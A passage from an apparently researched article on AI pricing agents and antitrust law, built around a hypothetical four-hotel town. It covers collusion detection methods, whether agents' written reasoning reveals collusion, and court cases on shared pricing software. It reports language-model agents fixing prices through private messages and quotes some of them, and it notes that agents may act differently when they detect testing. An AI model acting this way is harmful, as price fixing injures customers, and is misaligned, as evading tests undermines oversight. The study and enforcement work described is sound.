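Replays have limits too. Hartline and colleagues warn that a regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a pricing algorithm might receive, and that a firm could hide the inputs that trigger collusion, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Starting from real records reduces the first problem, because the copies receive what they actually received up to the moment of the change, but a firm could still hide the triggers. *Faithful yet Collusive* adds that an agent may adapt its reasoning if it detects that someone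 is testing it.

### Replacing one copy

The investigator can also give one hotel a different model and keep the other three copies. If the price falls toward $133, the high price depended on the model that hotel was using. If it stays at $205, the hotels didn't all need the same model to sustain it. The investigator needs to test more than one substitute, because in Lee's mixed markets the effect depended on which model joined. A fall after switching to DeepSeek might reflect DeepSeek's tendency to undercut, so it would be weak evidence of whether the original copies coordinated.

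A more informative substitute is an algorithm that maximizes its own profit each night. On the first night it charges $161 and earns $35.5 per potential guest instead of $20.1. If the other hotels do nothing, it keeps earning that amount, so the original copy was giving up $15.4 per potential guest every night even though the others would not have retaliated. If the others respond with deep cuts and the algorithm's average profit falls below $20.1, the original copy had a good commercial reason to stay at $205. An economist would expect this second result from tacit collusion. The investigator can also replace all four copies with such algorithms. If their prices settle near $133, that supports the estimate of the competitive price.

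A replacement that has to learn the market by trial and error needs testing first. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but two copies of one algorithm, UCB, stayed close to the highest price allowed. Two algorithms that took account of the rival's price settled near the competitive level within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000. Some very simple rules can also end up at high prices. When Bichler and colleagues matched language models with rules that slightly undercut the rival, the models posted high prices and the rules priced just below them. A price that stays high after the replacement therefore doesn't prove that it would be high without coordination.

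### Testing whether the hotels adopted the software together

Replays show what the copies did after the hotels installed them, but the hotels might have coordinated earlier by agreeing to buy the same pricing product. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) derives a test for such an agreement from the vendor's incentives.

The most a hotel will pay the vendor for its algorithm is the extra profit it expects from subscribing. Suppose each hotel decides independently whether to subscribe, and the vendor designs the algorithm to set a high average price. Subscribers benefit because other subscribers charge more, but a hotel that doesn't subscribe benefits even more because it can undercut them all. The high price therefore reduces what hotels will pay for the algorithm. In Harrington's model, the vendor does best by keeping the average price at the competitive level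 and selling an algorithm that adjusts prices more closely to changes in demand.

Now suppose the hotels have agreed that either all of them will subscribe or none will. A hotel that refuses would then have no high-priced subscribers to undercut, so refusing is no longer attractive. The vendor can act as a cartel manager and choose the prices that maximize the subscribers' joint profit. Each additional subscriber leaves one fewer competitor to undercut the group, so the average price rises as more hotels join.

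Harrington's model has many firms, each selling *a* − *bp* + *dP*, where *p* is its own price, *P* is its rivals' average price and *a* varies with demand. The table's figures come from putting Harrington's illustrative values (*b* = 1, *d* = 0.75, an average *a* of 100 and a cost of $10) into the model's formulas. This market is separate from the four hotels' market.

| Share of firms that subscribe | Average price if firms decide independently | Subscribers' average price if they decide jointly | Non-subscribers' price if subscribers decide jointly |
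|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $88 | $97 | $89 |
| 50% | $88 | $113 | $94 |
| 75% | $88 | $142 | $105 |

The investigator therefore checks whether subscribers' average price rises with the share of hotels that subscribe. The investigator could also use the last column to test whether non-subscribers' prices rise too, and whether subscribers charge more than non-subscribers. Harrington considers both tests less reliable, the first because non-subscribers may take time to react and the second because the two groups may have different costs.

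The test requires data on who subscribed, what they charged and what else affected prices. One town with four hotels offers very few levels of adoption to compare, so the investigator would want data from other towns that the vendor serves. The comparison can still miss an agreement if high-cost hotels subscribe first, because average prices may then fall as cheaper hotels join. It can also show prices rising with adoption when hotels decided independently, if the data come mainly from the high season, because wider adoption makes the algorithm respond more strongly to demand. Harrington regards the study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which used public data, as a proof of concept.

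With access to the algorithm, an investigator can run a version of the test that needs no market prices. The investigator feeds in many levels of demand and compares the recommended prices at two adoption rates. Wider adoption should raise recommended prices only when demand is above average if firms decided independently, but at almost every level of demand if they decided jointly. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, notes that plaintiffs could run this version only after a court had ordered the vendor to hand over its algorithm, but might be able to compare market prices using public data before suing.

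A vendor that knew about the test could design its algorithm to pass, but Harrington points out that this would cost it some profit. A more serious problem is that the test assumes the vendor tailors its algorithm to what firms in the market will pay. That may be true in variant D, but it describes variant A poorly, because hotels there use a general-purpose model that nobody designed for their town. Periodic retraining of the kind that Cao and Hu describe might also raise prices as more hotels shared a model, even if each had subscribed independently. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company retained him after he had started the study.

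### Auditing a hotel's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that needs only one seller's data. It measures *regret*, which is the extra profit the seller could have made, on average, by charging different prices while everyone else's prices stayed the same. There is a weak version and a strict one. *External regret* compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned if the seller had charged it every time. *Swap regret*, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. It is the largest value, over all replacement rules *σ*, of

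the average over all nights of [profit at *σ*(*p*) − profit at *p*]

where *p* is the price charged that night. One rule might replace $205 with $161 and leave $150 unchanged. External regret considers only rules that replace every price with the same one, so it can never exceed swap regret.

If all four hotels charge $205 every night, each gives up $15.4 per potential guest by not charging $161, and that amount is its regret on either measure. If they all charge $133, each has a regret of zero. A seller passes the strict audit if its swap regret is close to zero, which it can achieve whatever its rivals charge.

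A seller that varies its prices can pass the weak test while colluding. Hartline and colleagues give an example, with figures multiplied here by 100, in which two sellers have costs of $10 and $20. Each customer values each product at between $0 and $100. If each seller competed with one fixed price, they would charge about $50 and $55. Suppose the first seller can recognize customers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and charges everyone else $66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its external regret is zero or negative. But it would have earned more by keeping the $30 price and replacing $66 with $60, so its swap regret is positive.

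*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weak test can fail even when neither seller has special information. In its example, one seller leads another's learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both earn more than they would by competing, and the external regret of both shrinks toward zero. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that the strict test prevents this in the market where customers always choose the cheapest seller, because two sellers with no swap regret can each earn at most the margin from a single step on the scale of allowed prices. Prices in that market can still stay high if the sellers have no external regret but do have swap regret.

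The audit requires an estimate of what other prices would have earned. The original method works only if the algorithm gives every possible price some chance of being chosen and records those chances. The 2025 version drops this condition and makes the least favourable assumption about untried prices that the data allow. That could be harsh on a language model that names one price and keeps it. If a copy has charged $205 for months, its records contain no evidence about what $161 would have earned, and the audit counts that missing evidence against the hotel.

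The regulator may also not know the seller's costs, so the audit uses whichever cost within a plausible range gives the lowest regret. If the range for the four hotels stops at $120, a hotel that charges $205 still has a regret of about $8, but if the range extends to $174, its regret is zero and it passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness in simulations with an older type of pricing algorithm, which reached high prices and passed when the cost range was too wide. They conclude that the regulator must investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry.

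### Prompts, logs and written reasoning

For every night, the investigator should demand the full text that each copy received and produced, the model version and settings, the recommended price, and the price the hotel posted. Comparing the two prices shows whether managers followed the software. The exact version matters because vendors update their models. Lee ran the market with two Gemini and two GPT hotels ten times on each of two consecutive days, and the average collusion index rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The difference may have been chance, but Lee couldn't rule out that a provider had changed a model overnight. If a vendor no longer offers the version that the hotels used, an exact replay may be impossible.

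An instruction never to undercut the other hotels would be valuable evidence, but its absence would prove much less, since agents in many experiments reached high prices without one. Bichler and colleagues argue that an audit must also cover how the software presents market data, what form of answer it requests and how often it updates prices.

Searching the copies' written reasoning for suspicious words would give poor results, even though that reasoning looks like the most promising record because it resembles a manager's private notes. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents used a form of "collude" or "collusion" in 34 percent of their notes, compared with 23 percent for Gemini and 21 percent for Claude, although all-DeepSeek markets were much less collusive than all-Gemini or all-Claude markets. Even DeepSeek agents that had settled near the competitive price described the result as tacit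 collusion. The Gemini agents stuck at $300 described their unprofitable situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

*Faithful yet Collusive*, published in September 2026, tests nine models to see whether written reasoning can reveal collusion. For each two-firm market, a separate language model read the agents' reasoning and listed the causes and effects they described, such as a rival's price affecting their own. Statistical tests then identified which past prices and results helped to predict later ones. The study scored how closely the agents' descriptions matched these test results, from 0 to 1. It also compared the attitude the agents expressed, whether competitive, cooperative or neutral, with how they priced relative to their rivals.

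GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, with a score of 0.94, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest prices and a score of only 0.68, but it was open about its cooperative aims. Across the nine models, there was no significant relationship between how accurately a model's reasoning reflected its behaviour and how collusive the outcome was. An investigator who used inaccurate reasoning as a warning sign would therefore give GPT-5 a low priority. Anyone who read Claude's cooperative statements would see its aims, but checking whether its words matched its conduct would not flag it, because they did match. The study also tested eight of the models in markets with three firms, using a simpler method, and again found no sign that more collusive models reasoned less accurately. It had only six runs per model there and sorted attitudes into just three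 categories, so the rankings are less reliable than the general finding.

Written reasoning still helps an investigator decide what to test. Fish and colleagues replaced agents' notes in an experiment and found that the notes have some effect on prices. If a hotel's copy writes that the others will punish a price cut, the investigator can replay that night with the sentence removed and then with an actual price cut.

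### Errors, and the step from coordination to agreement

Any threshold for these tests will produce mistakes. Hartline, Long and Zhang design their audit around a chosen level of regret. A seller below that level should pass with high probability if its data are good enough, and a seller whose regret is at least twice that level should fail with high probability. There is no guarantee between those levels, so if the authority chose $2 per potential guest, a hotel with a regret of $3 could pass or fail. Such a hotel might be colluding mildly, or competing and still learning how guests respond to a new season. A lower threshold would catch more collusion but require more data to avoid failing competitive hotels.

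Some mistakes would remain even with unlimited data. A copy that has never tried a lower price can have the same regret as one that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation, and Lee cites research suggesting that some apparent collusion among older algorithms came from too little experimentation. Hotels can also pass a regret audit by exaggerating their costs, and copies that don't respond to price cuts can pass a retaliation test while charging $205. The investigator should have more confidence in a finding that several methods support, especially if those methods depend on different assumptions.

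Even a correct finding of coordination doesn't prove an agreement. A patient hotel that stays at $205 because it expects retaliation fails the regret audit. So would the petrol station owner who watches the sign across the road, and American law permits that conduct. Hartline and colleagues propose their audit as the basis for a new legal standard. Harrington's test is closer to the existing standard because it concerns whether firms made a joint decision, and he presents it as a plus factor to use alongside other evidence. But Harrington also recognizes, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend high prices without its customers' support or knowledge. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, would narrow the gap between coordination and agreement by treating algorithmic tacit collusion as a form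 of tacit agreement, with no need to prove shared intent.

Under the current approach, technical evidence can't distinguish variant A from variant B, because every replay, replacement and regret calculation gives the same result in both. The investigator has to use the managers' emails, contracts and testimony to find out what they knew and why they chose the model.

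## Whose act it is when agents coordinate, and what their messages prove

In the variant C records, one copy offers in a message to hold its price over a holiday weekend, and the other three accept. The hotels' managers may never have read this exchange. Before a court can use the messages against the hotels, it has to find that they passed between separate parties, because a conspiracy requires at least two, and that what a copy writes counts as an act of its hotel.

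### One model, four hotels

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. They ask whether the eighteen are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen agents, because each has its own task and memory. In their view, neither the model nor the running copy is a reliable unit for counting agents, because a group of copies may share one goal or work against each other.

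In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a parent company and its subsidiary count as separate actors under antitrust law. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and a former Regal officer then set up a competitor. Copperweld sent a warning letter to the supplier of the competitor's tubing mill. The supplier backed out, and the competitor opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld had conspired with Regal, its own subsidiary, and awarded damages that came to about $7.5 million after trebling.

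The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1 because they have a single set of interests, like a team of horses with "a single driver". Agreements between rivals are dangerous because they remove "the independent centers of decisionmaking that competition assumes and demands", but coordination between a company and its own subsidiary does not remove any such centers.

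The four hotels could try to use this reasoning. Their copies run on the same model with the same instruction, so perhaps the model is the driver and the messages are one decision-maker's notes to itself. Copies can behave very similarly. In one trial in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

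A court would probably reject the argument anyway, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams had formed a company to license their logos, and it gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence for headwear. A manufacturer that lost its own licence sued, and the teams replied that they were a single enterprise where logos were concerned. The Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the arrangement joined "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", not whether the teams seemed like one firm "in any metaphysical sense". The teams had separate owners and could have competed to sell their logos. They also called their licensing company a "single driver". The Court replied, quoting an earlier case, that a common interest "exists in every cartel", and that illegal restraints often serve the common interests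 of those who take part.

The hotels are more separate than the football teams. They have different owners and keep their own profits, and a hotel can sell a room without its rivals' help, whereas a team cannot play a match alone. The number of parties therefore depends on who owns the hotels, not on what software they run. If one chain wholly owned two of the four, the agents at those two could exchange any messages without colluding, even if they ran on different models. If the chain owned only part of the second hotel, the answer would be less certain, because *Copperweld* left that question open.

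### Whether handing over the price is already an agreement

The argument that the copies are one decision-maker could also backfire. If a single model makes all four pricing decisions, the town has lost the independent centres of decision-making that Section 1 protects. US enforcers have argued along these lines. In a case about Atlantic City casino hotels, FTC and DOJ (2024) told the court that concerted action exists whenever separate decision-makers join together. In a rental housing case, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), the agencies applied this to landlords who jointly delegate "key aspects of their decisionmaking to a common algorithm", which they considered illegal even if the landlords often departed from the recommended rents. Mintz's *DOJ Reaffirms Stance on Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025) reports that, after the change of administration, the Justice Department continued to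 argue that shared pricing algorithms can violate Section 1.

The word "jointly" matters because Section 1 requires an agreement. *Copperweld* concedes that this leaves a "gap", since one large firm can restrain trade exactly as much as two smaller firms that conspire, yet Section 1 does not reach the large firm acting alone. The loss of independent decisions explains why the law judges agreements so strictly, but it can't substitute for an agreement. Four hotels that each choose the same model for their own reasons have delegated separately. If their managers had agreed over dinner to hand their prices to the model, the delegation would be joint even if the copies never exchanged a message.

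It is also doubtful that copies of one model act as a single decision-maker in practice. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when two copies of one model had different instructions or data. Even copies that behave identically don't always help each other. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. The agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but then betrayed one another at the same moment and lost much of their reward.

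### Whether a copy's act is the hotel's act

A business is normally legally responsible for what its agents do. But Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be an agent under the common law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against calling software an agent just because it acts like one.

This gives the hotels less protection than it might seem to, because a copy that is not an agent is a tool, and businesses are responsible for how they use their tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

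American contract law also treats software as a tool. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that lets two computer programs form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Its drafters explained that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Asil and Wollmann (2024), in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, argue that courts could take the same approach to price fixing. A hotel that wanted to enforce a laundry contract negotiated by its copy of the model would find it awkward to argue that the same copy's promise to a rival could not be attributed to anyone.

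Asil and Wollmann also compare the copy to an employee. US courts hold a company criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. An act can fall within that scope even if the company expressly forbade it, as long as it is the kind of work the employee is authorized to do. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a company's liability under Section 1 and considered it irrelevant that no employee had been found guilty. In variant C, the hotel gave its copy the job of setting prices, and the copy made the arrangement to increase the hotel's profit, so both conditions appear to hold.

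Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law may stop working just when software becomes most autonomous, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. The objection is weaker for a copy whose whole job is pricing, but it matters whether the copy sets prices or only recommends them. A copy that posts prices itself can carry out what it promises. If a manager decides each price, the copy's acceptance of an offer doesn't commit the hotel to anything until the manager follows its recommendation.

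### What someone at the hotel has to know

Attributing the copy's act to the hotel may be enough for a civil case. A plaintiff must show that an agreement more likely than not existed and that it unreasonably restrained trade. Price fixing between rivals automatically meets the second requirement. Customers can then recover three times their losses, and a court can order the hotel to stop using the copy.

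A criminal conviction requires intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that acting with knowledge of the probable consequences satisfies the intent requirement. The defendant need not have wanted those consequences, but negligence and recklessness are insufficient.

In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, set out the department's view of whose knowledge counts. On this view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". It depends on what people knew and what they did about it, not on who wrote the code. An executive who knowingly uses software to do what would be illegal to do directly has the required intent. Prosecutors don't have to show that the executive knew it was a crime, and a lawyer's prior approval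 is no defence. Glad stressed that none of this previewed a charging theory. The speech also discussed a shared model as a possible hub for rivals' confidential data.

Asil and Wollmann look for the intent in the software instead. In July 2023, they told ChatGPT to act as "PricingGPT", posed as the manager of its competitor, and offered to raise prices by 20 percent if it did the same. It accepted. Asked other questions, it wrote that collusion raises prices, harms consumers and is illegal in most jurisdictions. They argue that these answers amount to knowledge of the probable consequences. They compare the model to a psychopath, whom criminal law holds responsible for an act he knows society condemns, even though he doesn't feel that it is wrong.

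This evidence is weak. ChatGPT sometimes replied to the same offer that it had no authority to accept, and in one answer it recommended a strategy that complied with antitrust law. A model's ability to describe the harm cartels do when asked does not show that this knowledge affected the price it chose.

Asil and Wollmann also point to the doctrine of collective corporate knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit combined what several employees knew, although no single employee knew enough to be guilty. Asil and Wollmann acknowledge contrary decisions from other appeals courts. Courts would also need to extend the doctrine to cover variant C, because if nobody at the hotel knew about the messages, there is no human knowledge to combine.

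Harrington, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Price-Setting Agents*, argues that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules, with no human intervention, does not violate Section 1. The apparent conflict with Asil and Wollmann arises partly because they consider a different case. Harrington's programs learn to keep prices high through repeated play and send no messages, whereas Asil and Wollmann's example involves an explicit offer that a human manager accepts. Variant C also has an explicit offer, but no human makes or accepts it.

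The table applies these rules to one hotel in variant C. The assessments are predictions by analogy, not holdings.

| What the hotel's manager did | Civil case against the hotel | Criminal case against the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Told the copy to settle prices with rivals' copies | Strong | Strong |
| Read the messages and kept using the copy's prices | Strong | Plausible, and stronger the longer this went on |
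| Knew the copy could message rivals but never checked | Good, if the court attributes the copy's acts to the hotel | Weak, because recklessness is not enough |
| Asked only for profit and knew of no channel | The same, with more room to dispute attribution | Very weak |

A criminal case against the hotel itself, rather than its manager, would be hardest to make in the last two rows, because the court would have to either find the intent in the software or stretch the collective knowledge doctrine.

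### When the firm asked only for profit

*Operational Agency* (2026) calls the problem in the last row the "algorithmic cartel" puzzle: who is liable when an AI system, and no human, appears to have designed the price-fixing scheme? *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion even when a firm explicitly stated in its prompt that it did *not* intend to collude. Two other experiments let agents send messages without suggesting that they use them to coordinate.

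*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, put three buyers and three sellers, all language models, in an eight-round auction. Each seller named an asking price and each buyer a bid, without seeing the others' current offers, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. Each agent had instructions to maximize its total profit. The prompt also described the agent as a pure execution algorithm, with risk checks left to somebody else. The agents could, but didn't have to, message each other through a system similar to WhatsApp.

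OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. The table shows how often each model's conduct scored 7 or more.

| Model | Share of games | Model | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| o4-mini | 62% | Grok 3 Mini | 30% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57% | DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |
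| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% | Grok 3 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | | |

Many of the messages would look very damaging in court. A DeepSeek agent proposed a minimum price of $70 to the other sellers and asked, "Agree?" A Gemini agent wrote, "We must stay firm and not undercut." Grok 4 proposed that the sellers take turns winning the highest bid.

The percentages are less reliable than the quotations. The scores came from a language model that was one of the 13 under test, and they included some conduct that is not price fixing between rivals. In a version where sellers couldn't message each other, a Claude agent offered to ask $40 if a buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at $52. The scorer gave this 9 out of 10. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price may break the rules of a sealed auction, but they are not competitors fixing a price. Some games also mixed models from different companies,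 so the study can't show whether copies of one model are especially likely to form a cartel.

Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, is closer to the four hotels. Between three and eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that their costs were identical, warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic does not give the number of runs or identify the model, so there is no rate to compare with those in the auction study.

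These results make it harder for a hotel to call its copy's messages unforeseeable. A pricing agent has no obvious need to contact competitors, and a firm that gives it a profit target and a private channel to rivals' agents now has public warning of what may happen. This helps a civil plaintiff much more than a prosecutor, because ignoring a known risk is recklessness, and *Gypsum* requires more than that for a criminal conviction.

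### Agreement, invitation or signal

In *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court said that a conspiracy may be found in a course of dealing as well as in an exchange of words. Asil and Wollmann draw on a leading antitrust treatise to argue that outward signs of assent are enough, whatever either side privately intended. By that standard, the holiday weekend exchange in variant C is an agreement, because one copy made a conditional promise about price and three accepted it. The Department of Justice maintains that an agreement to fix prices is unlawful whether or not the parties keep to it, so the agreement would still have been unlawful if a copy had accepted and then charged $161.

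If the other copies had refused or ignored the offer, and each hotel had kept pricing independently, the offer would have been only an invitation. According to a 1983 lawsuit that Asil and Wollmann describe, the president of American Airlines called the chairman of Braniff, a rival airline, and proposed that both raise certain fares by 20 percent. Braniff's chairman did not accept. Without acceptance, there is no agreement to punish under Section 1, though other laws may apply.

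Silence followed by matching prices is harder to classify. The FTC's *Statement of Interest of the United States* in the Atlantic City case emphasizes that price fixing doesn't require direct communication, and in *Interstate Circuit* the distributors accepted the proposal by complying with it. But if the hotels were already charging $205, staying there proves little, because they might have stayed there anyway. The evidence would be much stronger if one copy had privately proposed $225 and all four had moved to $225 the same night, with no rise in demand to explain it.

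A public announcement is weaker evidence still. If a copy posts on its hotel's website that rates will stay at $205 through the holiday, rivals can read the post, but it is also useful to guests. A message on a channel that guests can't see lacks the innocent purpose of informing them.

Even clear messages may have had little effect on prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, its agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. A small effect on prices would not excuse an agreement under the per se rule, but it could greatly reduce what customers recover. Suppose the price falls from $205 to $190 when variant C is replayed with the messages blocked. The agreement then overcharged each guest $15 a night, and trebled damages would be $45. If the price falls to $133 instead, the overcharge is $72 and trebled damages would be $216.

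### Once the hotel finds the messages

A manager who reads the messages on Monday and lets the copy set Tuesday's prices moves from the last row of the earlier table to the second. In the Justice Department's view, intent begins when the manager keeps relying on the system with that knowledge. The hotel therefore has to close the channel, stop using prices that came out of the exchange, and set its own independently of what the copies arranged. It should keep the logs, which show who knew what and when. If its copy only received an offer, the hotel should make sure the copy neither accepts nor acts on it.

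Anthropic's result suggests that closing the channel may not bring the price down. A hotel that still charges $205 afterwards will need to show that it reached that price independently, because a court could otherwise infer that the old agreement is still in force.

The hotel also has to decide quickly whether to report itself. Under the Justice Department's leniency programme, the first company to come forward and meet its conditions avoids criminal conviction, and so do its cooperating employees. All four hotels have copies of the same messages, so any of them could report first, as could an insider. In January 2026 the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about bid rigging in online used-car auctions. Glad noted that pricing software leaves many potential witnesses, including the engineers who built it and the account managers who sold it, and warned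 that a company can lose its chance at leniency while its general counsel is still arranging meetings.

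## When a shared vendor can join rivals in one agreement

In variant D, each hotel deals only with the vendor, which pools confidential data from all four to recommend a price to each, so there are no messages for a manager to find. American courts have long accepted that rivals can reach an agreement through a go-between, but they have only recently begun to decide when pricing software counts as a go-between.

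### How a supplier can connect its customers

Lawyers call this kind of agreement a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. The hub is a common supplier or customer, the spokes are the rivals that deal with it, and the *rim* is the agreement among the rivals. Any supplier with several competing customers has spokes, including the laundry that washes all four hotels' sheets. The rim turns separate contracts into price fixing between rivals, which is illegal per se. Without a rim, a court examines each contract separately, usually under the rule of reason.

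In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema company was the hub and the eight film distributors were the spokes. The Supreme Court found a rim, meaning an agreement among the distributors, because they joined the plan "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". According to the key passage, quoted in the Western District of Washington's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (2024), each distributor soon learned that the others had joined, and they continued the arrangement for two more years.

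A software vendor could make the same kind of offer by telling all four hotels that the others have received its proposal, and that prices will rise only if every hotel shares its data and follows the recommendations. If all four then signed up, a court could find a rim under the reasoning of the 1939 case, without any new doctrine for AI. Vendors are seldom so explicit, so most of the recent litigation concerns what a court may infer from how the software works and how customers use it.

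### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on lawsuits by guests over hotels' use of room-pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. Both courts were reviewing complaints, so they had to assume the guests' factual allegations were true and ask whether those facts could amount to a violation.

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Judge Bea, 2025) is a Ninth Circuit decision about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the same pricing software. The hotels adopted it one by one between 2004 and 2014. Each gave it detailed pricing and occupancy data and received recommended rates at least daily. Hotel guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to buy the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed that claim for lack of supporting facts. On appeal, the guests dropped it and argued instead that the hotels' separate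 licences, taken together, had raised prices.

Bea held that the licences didn't restrain trade in hotel rooms. A licence obliged the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but left the hotel free to set its own rates and use other products. Bea imagined a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino. The hotels might all start selling late check-outs, but they would still be competing for guests. A rule against using a rival's supplier could force a hotel to settle for a worse one. On this reasoning, rivals may independently buy the same tool, even if each knows the others have it.

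Three footnotes limit the decision. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if the vendor shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. If the hotels had agreed with one another to follow the vendor's recommendations, their freedom to reject those recommendations would not protect them. Bea also left open whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving someone else binding power over its prices. That question matters for pricing agents that post prices without a manager's approval.

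The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing Petition* (2025) reported. In March 2026, the guests asked the Supreme Court to review it. The Court declined on April 20, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The ruling remains in force in the Ninth Circuit's western states, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was right.

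On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit about Atlantic City casino hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* These guests did claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. They alleged that the software processed each hotel's live, non-public prices and occupancy along with the same data from its rivals, then loaded the resulting rates directly into the hotels' booking systems. A hotel could change a rate only through an override meant for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they used it. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. In 2022, they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

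The trial judge had found no agreement among the hotels themselves, partly because they had adopted the software over 14 years. The Third Circuit replied that the alleged conspiracy was to use the software at the same time, not to buy it at the same time. Citing a brief from the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that supported the guests, the judges added that AI tools change as they take in new data. Collusion could therefore begin years after a hotel installs the software.

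The trial judge had also wanted the guests to explain how the software combined the hotels' data. The appeals judges thought this unreasonable, because the guests could not examine Cendyn's proprietary software until the case moved forward. The hotels' final say over their rates did not matter either, because rivals who agree on a price have fixed it even if they sometimes depart from it.

The judges found a rim mainly because each hotel allegedly knew that its recommendations drew on data from all the hotels, and that the others knew this too. Each could therefore follow the software "knowing that their competitors would not lower their room rates". The guests also alleged that a former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that the company had led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

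The opinion is less convincing where it infers collusion from hotels keeping room rates high as occupancy fell. Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble. In 2019, casinos brought in about 55 percent of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City, compared with 19 percent for rooms. The judges reasoned that a hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its rates, and that keeping them high made sense only if the others would not undercut it. They could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. But tacit collusion, which is legal, could also explain the high rates. Gambling revenue makes a price cut more tempting, yet a hotel may still expect its rivals to match the cut and win those guests back. The judges had acknowledged this problem earlier in the opinion but thought the casino business made this case different.

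The 90 percent figure comes from Cendyn's statements about its customers, but Bea noted that the record did not show how often the hotels in the Las Vegas case had followed the software.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed with one another through the vendor |
| Confidential data | Each hotel supplied its own, with no allegation that the vendor used it to advise rivals | The vendor used every hotel's data to advise all of them |
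| Following recommendations | 90 percent according to the vendor's marketing, with no duty to follow | 90 percent, with obstacles to overriding |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says they can largely be reconciled, because the Third Circuit relied on allegations that the Ninth Circuit had called relevant but missing from the case before it. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says the circuits are arguably split, because they reached opposite results about the same product in the same industry.

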